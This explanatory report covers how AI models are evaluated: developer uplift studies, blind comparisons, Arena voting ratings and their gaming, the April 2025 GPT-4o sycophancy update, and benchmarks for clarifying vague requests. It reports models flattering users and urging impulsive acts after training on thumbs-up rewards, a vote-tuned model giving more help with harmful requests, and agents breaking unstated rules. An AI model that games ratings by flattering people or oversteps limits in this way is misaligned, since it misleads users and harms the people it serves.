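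METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said that working without AI had become like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The study was therefore most likely to miss the developers who expected the most from AI, and the tasks they expected it to help with most. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

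Developers' hopes for AI may be partly justified. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall. If that estimate is right, developers have some idea of where AI helps, even if they overestimate how much.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR thinks the value figures are plausible but may well be too high. Researchers looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. They could see the finished work in only two cases and concluded that both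 people had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, which would mean that expectations can lower estimates as well as raise them.

METR's more recent *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies less on asking people, using internal performance data as well as surveys and interviews. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding concerns a whole company's progress,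 so it doesn't show whether individual employees judge their own gains correctly.

### Hiding the model's name

In a blind comparison, the judge sees the answers but not which model wrote them, so a model's reputation can't directly affect the verdict. To measure the effect of the names, researchers can show the same answers to two similar groups and reveal the models' names to only one. If 50% prefer model A's answers when the names are hidden and 62% when they are visible, showing the names raised A's share by 12 percentage points. Public voting leaderboards generally hide the names until after the vote, so the results of Morabito and colleagues don't directly apply to them.

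In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, ran an informal blind poll on X. Followers compared answers from GPT-4 and the newly released GPT-4.5 to five humorous prompts. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-4.5 received 56%, 43% and 35% of the vote on the first three. GPT-4.5 won only one of the five, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5 every time and attributed the difference to "high taste". But Karpathy presumably knew which answers came from the new model, so expectation could explain the preference equally well. A friend could have tested this by shuffling similar pairs and asking Karpathy to choose again without knowing which model wrote each answer. Five prompts are also too few to rank two models.

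A website launched in August 2025 let anyone compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the older model that many users wanted back. Visitors chose between unlabelled answers to the same prompts over several rounds and then learned which model they had preferred, according to VentureBeat. The site's creator told both models to give short answers without formatting because it was otherwise "too easy to see which one is which", in a comment quoted by First AI Movers. The results users posted on social media were split. People who post their results are not a random sample, so the site was more useful for helping individuals learn their own preferences than for determining which model was more popular.

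Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, also compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, using a more detailed procedure. Its evaluators marked qualities such as tone, explained their reasons in writing and chose between "Model A" and "Model B" on a seven-point scale. Overall, they slightly preferred GPT-4o. Surge AI described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional". A regular user might recognise such distinct personalities without seeing the models' names, in which case hiding the names would do little to keep expectations from affecting the ratings.

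To make the models harder to recognise, the voting site removed formatting and used a version of GPT-5 that didn't reason before answering, so visitors were judging different systems from the ones many people used every day. If someone prefers GPT-5 because it lays out a long answer clearly or works through a hard problem first, a test like this can't detect that preference.

Most blind tests also compare single answers, while many complaints are about longer use. Staff at Every, for example, found over the course of a week that Opus 5 stopped before finishing its work. Someone who has used a model for months also knows how to phrase requests and which mistakes to look for. A blind test with new prompts leaves out this advantage, even though it is a good reason for that person not to switch.

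A model's reputation has less room to influence people's verdicts when they judge its longer work against a fixed standard than when they are asked how good the model seems in general. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and asked whether the results met the standard for an employee. None of the models met it, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

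METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had AI, nobody had to agree to work without it. The pilot measured success by the script's running time, not by participants' opinions of their model. A company choosing between two models could adapt this design by giving each a code name for a few weeks and collecting employees' ratings before revealing which was which.

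## What votes and thumbs-up ratings measure

A blind comparison shows which of two answers one person preferred. Public "arenas" collect hundreds of thousands of these choices and use them to rate each model. The best-known one opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. AI companies also collect quicker feedback in their own apps, where users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Both kinds of feedback record what people liked at the time, and companies use them to choose and train models.

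### How votes become a rating

On Arena, a visitor types a request and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each AI model gets one number, its rating *R*, and the formula gives the chance that model A's answer beats model B's:

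P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, A's chance of winning is 50%. If A leads by 20 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so A's chance is 1/1.89, or about 53%. A 100-point lead gives 64% and a 200-point lead gives 76%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a change in a model's rating doesn't by itself show that the model has changed.

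The site uses logistic regression to find the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 64 of 100. Rating gaps of 100 points would fit both results, but they predict that A will beat C in 76 of 100. If A actually wins 70, no set of ratings fits all three results exactly. The best fit is a gap of about 83 points between A and B and between B and C, which predicts 62, 62 and 72 wins. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows Arena's method and counts a tie or a rejection of both answers as half a win for each model.

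People often call these ratings "Elo scores", after the system used in chess. Arena used Elo at first, but according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), it switched because Elo updates the ratings after every vote, so the same votes in a different order give different results.

Giving each model a single rating assumes that its strength is the same against every opponent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this assumption on 1.8 million votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied only 60.3%. A likely reason is that related models write alike, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. But for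 judging whether a new version beats the old one, the votes between those two are a better guide than the gap between their ratings, which tends to understate the difference.

### Large gaps and small gaps

Over a wide range of models, the ratings agree closely with benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared 53 models' Arena ratings with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The correlation was 0.93, and the rank correlation, which considers only the order, was 0.92. This is strong evidence that people's impressions track performance, even though Arena's visitors ask whatever they like and have no answer key. Epoch AI found a lower median rank correlation, 0.73, among 17 individual benchmarks, although an index should correlate more strongly because it averages out the quirks of individual tests.

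Benchmarks and user votes agree less when the models are closer in ability. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including both old and new ones pushes correlations up. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which covers 20 models, another benchmark index had a rank correlation of 0.75 with Arena ratings but 0.97 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then asked people to compare the assistants blind. Benchmark progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the votes. WildBench, on which an AI judge rates chat answers, matched the votes most closely (0.95). Competition mathematics scores showed no clear relationship with the votes (0.10 on one contest and −0.30 on another).

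Votes can reflect large differences in performance much better than small ones. Suppose a model's rating is the sum of its performance and everything else voters like, and that the two are uncorrelated. Suppose also that, across all models, performance has a standard deviation of 100 points and everything else has one of 35. The correlation between rating and performance is then 100/√(100² + 35²), or 0.94. Among the leading models, performance might have a standard deviation of only 20 points, while everything else still has one of 35. Even if people vote the same way as before, the correlation drops to 20/√(20² + 35²), or 0.50.

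The top models on the leaderboard now have very similar scores. In the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's results. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models that lead Epoch's index, came seventh with 1503, the same score as the much older Opus 4.6. Under the formula, Carbon should get about 53% of the votes against either of them. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. A week earlier, IT之家 had listed Opus 4.8 at 1482, about 20 points below Opus 4.6, the model it was meant to improve on.

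Random error can also be larger than the gap between two models. In early September, IT之家 reported Fable 5 at 1507 and Opus 4.6 at 1505, with margins of error of 5 and 4 points. The 2-point gap between them therefore had a margin of error of about 6 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a very small number of votes can change which models rank at the top.

Two models can also get similar votes when one performs much better. In the METR pilot described above, people made much faster progress with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, yet Arena's voters rated them almost the same. Both models can answer most questions that people are likely to ask on such a site, so the difference shows mainly on long, difficult tasks that few people would bring there.

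### What else moves a vote

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They had an AI model score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy and style affected the vote. The table converts some of their estimates into vote shares for a voter with average tastes, leaving out cases where the voter rejects both answers.

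| Difference between two otherwise identical answers | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains emoji | 52% |
| Sounds tentative | 48% |

Accuracy has the largest effect overall, but most of that effect comes from avoiding bad answers. Once an answer is fairly accurate, making it longer can win as many votes as making it fully correct. Errors by the AI judge may partly explain this, since noisy accuracy scores make accuracy look less important than it is. A second AI model rescored a sample, and its ratings of accuracy as low, middling or high matched the first judge's about 81% of the time.

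Users' tastes differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table and 46% dislike emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter answers. Assertive wording made almost no difference on average, though some voters liked it and others didn't. These estimates hold accuracy fixed, so they don't show whether a confident tone makes voters more likely to mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

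Length mattered even more in the votes Huang and colleagues collected, where the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of this preference for longer answers is reasonable, because several models gave very short answers that may have left out things people wanted to know.

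Tone also affects votes. In 2025 Arena used an AI model to label the tone of answers and found that "very positive" ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to make fun of them. Arena warns that cheerful answers might also have better content, so tone may not explain all of these wins.

The effect of agreeing with the user is harder to isolate. The AI researcher John Schulman, quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Arena and thumbs-up buttons both work this way. Someone who asks whether their poem is good is more likely than a stranger to enjoy being told yes. Having a stranger rate the answer would reduce this bias, but the user knows better what they wanted, and the stranger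 might misjudge it.

Some influences on votes have nothing to do with the answer. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in these votes people favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both effects. A rival leaderboard from the data company Scale AI also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

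### Adjusting for style

Arena can estimate how much style affects the votes and remove that effect from the ratings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds extra terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, which is easiest to see if we write the formula in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing):

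log-odds that A beats B = (R_A − R_B) × (ln 10)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each *z* measures how the two answers differ in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists). Each *γ* (gamma) is the weight voters give to that feature, and the software estimates these weights together with the ratings. For length, *z* starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of those lengths. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give 20/1020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33, so a 20-token difference counts for more when the answers are short. The software then rescales *z* so that one unit is one standard deviation.

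The length weight that Arena published in 2024 was 0.249, which means that between two models with equal ratings, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. The other three weights were all below 0.04. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena had tried the adjustment to reduce the mismatch between the leaderboard and many users' experience, and these changes did reduce it. Arena has used the adjusted ratings by default since May 2025.

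In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, the adjustment shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 points to 208. It also eliminated the 21-point lead that NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, had held over the best of the ten.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. Explaining its reasoning step by step may make a model's answer both longer and more accurate, so the adjustment could remove some real quality along with the padding. The adjustment may also miss a lot, since humour, warmth and flattery aren't among the four features. When Arena tried adjusting for tone and emoji as well, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. There is also no single correct amount to remove, because a reader who finds headings useful has a good reason to vote for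 them. The adjusted rating therefore measures something different from the raw one, roughly which model people would prefer if all of them formatted their answers alike.

### When the rating becomes the target

A high rating is good publicity, so companies have a reason to train for it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. In an arena, a company can raise its rating by making a model more capable or by making its answers more appealing. If appeal is easier to improve, a company that cares only about the rating will work on appeal, and the rating will become a worse measure of capability.

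When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the leaderboard ranked an experimental version that differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the arena's complaint that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but they were for a model that people couldn't download.

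Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made a broader criticism. Cohere Labs, which led the paper, had submitted its own model and noticed that the model appeared in fewer battles than companies' closed models, according to a passage that Willison quotes. When the team asked why, it learned that a few companies were testing several versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that took second place. It also found that closed models appeared in more battles and were less likely to be removed, which gave their makers more data to learn from. Cohere competes with those companies, so it had an interest in the outcome.

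Choosing the highest-rated of many variants inflates a score through luck, even when the variants are equally good. If a company tests 27 such variants and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the top rating will be about 10 points too high on average, enough to move up several places in today's crowded ranking. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this advantage disappears quickly because a released model keeps collecting new votes. New votes do correct for luck, but if the variants really differ, the winner will be the one that best suits the arena's voters, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena also said it would state openly that every company may test several variants, and show more clearly which models it had retired.

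Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out its current rules. A company that offers a model on Arena before its official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, but an earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gave the top ten extra weight.

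These rules address lucky scores and substitutions like Meta's. Companies can still test many variants and receive the conversations, so they can keep tuning their models to the voters. Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with AI developers if they buy its evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualized revenue from Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million by June.

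Huang and colleagues tested what happens when developers train on votes. After the first round, each of the ten AI agents received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA's assistant, and the median change across all ten was a gain of 28 points. Their benchmark results barely changed, and the changes in votes and in benchmarks were unrelated. One model gained 68 points with voters but also gave much more help with harmful requests than before.

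The model that started with the shortest answers gained the most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its adjusted rating rose from 207 points behind NVIDIA's assistant to 35 behind. The fuller answers may have been more useful, or the adjustment may not have removed the whole effect of such a large change in length. So training on votes doesn't necessarily make a model worse, but a higher rating afterward is poor evidence that the model has become more capable.

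### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs-up ratings caused a more serious failure at OpenAI. On 24 April 2025 the company began to release an update to GPT-4o in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

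OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and memories of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

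A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.6 on thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs-up makes up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer gets 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.6*w* and the flattering one gets 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*. The honest answer scores higher when *w* is below 0.4, and the flattering one scores higher when *w* is above it. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer the model learns to prefer, even though neither reward has changed. Lambert suspects that the thumbs-up reward was too easy to exploit.

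Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its offline tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few subjective doubts against the fact that users seemed to like the update, and chose to launch it.

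By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

Each source of evidence had a different blind spot.

| Evidence | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up clicks | Whether an answer pleased or annoyed someone enough to click | Whether the answer was true or good for that person |
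| Offline tests | Faults for which someone had written a test | Sycophancy, which no launch test measured |
| Safety tests | Mainly dangerous help for malicious users | Harmful encouragement in ordinary conversations |
| A/B test | Clicks, preferences and usage among real users | Why people liked the model, and what happened to them later |
| Vibe checks | Odd behaviour that nobody had thought to test | How common or serious the behaviour was |

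The A/B test was not a fully independent check on the update, because it counted thumbs-up clicks and the update had trained the model to earn them. Either a better model or a more flattering one would have done well on this measure, so the result didn't show whether the model had improved or had only become more flattering.

The test may also have been right about most conversations. Lambert suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. Suppose 95% of conversations are about everyday tasks and go slightly better than before. In the other 5%, the model encourages users to make bad decisions, and they are pleased too. Clicks and usage would rise in both groups, so the average would look good.

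### How much to trust the testers

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its testers' vibe checks. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". Here the testers had noticed something real, and OpenAI should have investigated it before launching.

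But only some of the testers had doubts, and they hadn't diagnosed the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but didn't ask testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The case is also famous because the launch went wrong. An update that felt slightly off to a few testers and then worked well would have attracted no attention, and OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens. Lambert notes that models often feel odd during development and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them.

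Without that record, we can't tell how reliable such feelings are. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers warn about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. They would then warn about 4 faulty updates and 28 or 29 sound ones, so only about one warning in eight would be correct. An update that drew a warning would still be more than twice as likely to be faulty as the average update, which would be a good reason to look further. But blocking every such update would stop about seven sound updates for each faulty one.

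Testers' vague doubts are most useful when they lead to a specific test. If testers think a model has become too agreeable, they can show it the same business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own idea and sometimes as a rival's, and measure how much its assessment changes. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

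## Why understanding an unclear request is hard to score

A manager gives an AI model a 20-page report and writes, "Make this shorter for Thursday's board meeting." The manager may want the same report in tighter prose, a one-page summary, or a version without the sections the board has already read. This request is underspecified, meaning it doesn't make clear everything the model needs to know to do what the user wants.

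People often write requests like this, and many vibe-testers do it on purpose to see how a model copes. Coping well is hard to score because it takes at least three abilities. The model has to notice that the request has several readings, guess well from clues such as the length of the manager's earlier board papers, and know when to stop guessing and ask a question that settles what the user meant. A model that asks about everything notices every gap but wastes the user's time, and one that never asks may still be right most of the time if most people who write "make this shorter" want the same thing.

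### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, a wrong guess costs the user *L*, and a question that settles the matter costs *c*. If the model goes ahead, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the cost is *c*. So it should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong version of the report would waste 30 minutes of the manager's time, and reading and answering a question would take 2. If the model's guess has a 70% chance of being right, guessing would waste 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If the chance is 95%, guessing would waste only 1.5 minutes on average, so it should go ahead. The break-even probability is *p* = 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the time a question takes and *L* is the time a wrong report wastes. Here it is about 93%.

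How confident a model should be before it guesses instead of asking depends on the stakes. If a paragraph takes 5 minutes to redo, a model that is 70% sure should guess, because guessing would waste 1.5 minutes on average. If a wrong guess would delete ten hours of work, the model should ask even when it is 99% sure, because guessing would waste 6 minutes on average. A model that follows a fixed rule, such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure", will therefore ask too often about small jobs and too rarely about risky ones.

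Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to judge whether a question is worth asking, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies their approach to AI agents. The value of a question is the agent's expected performance after hearing the answer minus its expected performance if it acts now. The agent should ask if this value exceeds the burden of asking. In the paper's tests, models estimated these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

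*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same calculation instead of choosing the question that reduces uncertainty most. A question can be informative and still not be worth asking. For example, the manager could tell the model a lot about who sits on the board, but if every member wants one page, the answer wouldn't change what the model should write.

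The simple rule also assumes that the user can answer. If a question has a chance *q* of settling the matter, the model should ask when *q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*. When the model is 70% sure of its guess and the question has a 20% chance of settling the matter, asking about the report saves 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 minutes on average but takes 2, so it's no longer worthwhile.

### How researchers build the tests

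To score a model's guess, researchers need to know what the user meant. Usually they take a complete task, delete some of the information and keep the original task as the answer key. In one task from *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to count the lines in a text file and submit the number. A vaguer version reads "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." Another version includes the file's name but not what to do with the file. The correct answer to all three versions is the line count.

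Deleting information from a request can make a bad test if the agent can easily fill the gap, or if the shortened request is complete on its own. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, check for both problems by running agents several times on each shortened task. If every run fails, the missing information is critical. They call the task divergent if some runs succeed and the results differ, and benign if every run succeeds. If every run reaches the same "wrong" result, an AI judge checks whether the agents have correctly done a different task. For example, deleting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. This check removed 18 of the 233 shortened tasks in one batch.

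*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered each of 750 programming problems in three ways: removing the purpose, removing a technical requirement, and replacing a precise term with a vague one. Two experts rated 50 of the results about as natural as real questions from Stack Overflow, a programmers' help site (4.1 and 4.3 out of 5). Even if the altered problems sound natural, the automated deletions may not match what real users leave out, which tends to be information that seems obvious to them or that they don't know matters.

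*ClarEval* also argues that ordinary coding benchmarks encourage models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a clarifying question earns nothing, a model should guess even when it has only a 5% chance of being right.

### Missing goals and missing rules

AM-Bench, released in October 2026, has 48 tasks, such as writing a sales report, scheduling a meeting and setting folder permissions. Each task has one complete version and six in which information about the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) is either vague or missing. Five models attempted each version three times with each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

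The scoring separates completion (doing the required work) from compliance (keeping to the original task's rules). A run succeeds only if it achieves both. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Request | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success if someone answered the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
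| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Vague context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Vague constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

On average, vague or missing goals cut completion by 57.2 points. Vague or missing constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0 points. When the goal is unclear, the user can usually see that the work is unfinished. When the constraints are unclear, the agent finishes the job, and the user may not find out for some time that it opened a file it shouldn't have. Gaps in context cut completion by 51 points and raised token use by about 60%, perhaps because the agents spent longer searching through possible sources.

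Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what to do with the text file counted as having failed. The last column estimates the results if the questions had been answered. It replaces the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information.

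Without answers, agents did worse with a missing goal than with a vague one. The estimate implies that with answers they would have done better with the missing goal. A likely reason is that an agent has to ask when it has no goal, but can start work on a vague one without asking. Pu and colleagues similarly observed that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident, wrong assumptions, while deleting the information entirely sometimes made the gap easier to notice.

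The gaps also changed the models' ranking. With complete requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates. Averaged over the six kinds of gap, they came fourth and fifth of the five models, with 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash led with 24.8%, followed by GLM-5.3 with 23.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 19.5%. V4 Pro, which was last on complete requests, was first when the goal was missing.

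The harness also affected the scores. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised V4 Pro's average by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Agents asked something in 26.6% of runs with NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. NullClaw trails OpenAI's Codex harness by 2.3 points if questions go unanswered, but leads it by an estimated 6.4 if they are answered. The models rank in the same order either way, so unanswered questions don't explain why the two GPT models fell.

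Even among requests with the same kind of gap, which model does better can depend on what the tester measures. When the constraints were vague, V4 Flash scored 5.0 points higher than GLM-5.3 on the share of work completed but 12.7 points lower on success rate, because it broke more rules.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models notice that a question is ambiguous separately from whether they ask about it. It used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one condition, ten models simply answered the questions. In another, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows results for six of the models, as percentages of questions.

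| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification | Clear questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 | 62 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 52 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 68 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 62 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 30 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

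Most of the models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but all of them asked for clarification on fewer than 5%. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that raters find helpful, so models learn not to express doubt.

The evidence that the models can recognize ambiguity is weaker than the first column suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with gaps of about 24 points. The instructions for the judging task listed many ways a question can be ambiguous, which may have made the models more likely to flag questions.

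All the models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may ask questions more often. How often a model asks also depends on the set-up. When Pu and colleagues gave agents a way to question the user, GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of runs on a benchmark of software tool use, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything on a set of programming tasks.

How often a model asks clarifying questions is a poor measure of whether it knows when to ask. Suppose half of all requests are vague, and two models each ask about 85% of those. If the first also asks about 85% of the clear requests, it makes the right choice half the time. If the second asks about only 15% of the clear requests, it makes the right choice 85% of the time. *CLEAT* (2026) reports this pattern among methods that asked about vague requests equally often but differed substantially in how well they judged when a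 question was needed.

Telling a model to ask more doesn't reliably fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their training method therefore gives one reward for asking only when the request is ambiguous, and another for asking questions whose answers make the correct final answer more likely.

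### Charging for needless questions

A test can penalize an agent for each question it asks. Pu and colleagues divide the improvement in an agent's results by the number of questions it asked. On the tool-use benchmark, asking questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 points, but Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions as GPT-5.2.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced RegretBench, which scores whole conversations. Each conversation begins with a question that has several possible meanings, one of which the test secretly assigns to a simulated user. The model can ask up to five questions before it answers. It earns 1 point for finding the right meaning, then loses points for every token it writes and for unhelpful questions, such as ones that don't distinguish between the possible meanings or that come after the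 meaning is clear.

| Model | Found the right meaning | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (reasoning on) | 73% | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

K2-Think V2 found the right meaning about as often as DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it scored far below K2-V2, which almost never asked questions and was usually wrong. Most of the points K2-Think V2 lost were for length. It asked between three and four times as many questions as GPT-4.1, but its token penalty was about 40 times as large. The penalty measures how much the model writes, not how much trouble it causes the user. A short question that requires looking through old emails may take the user more effort than a long one they can answer with "yes".

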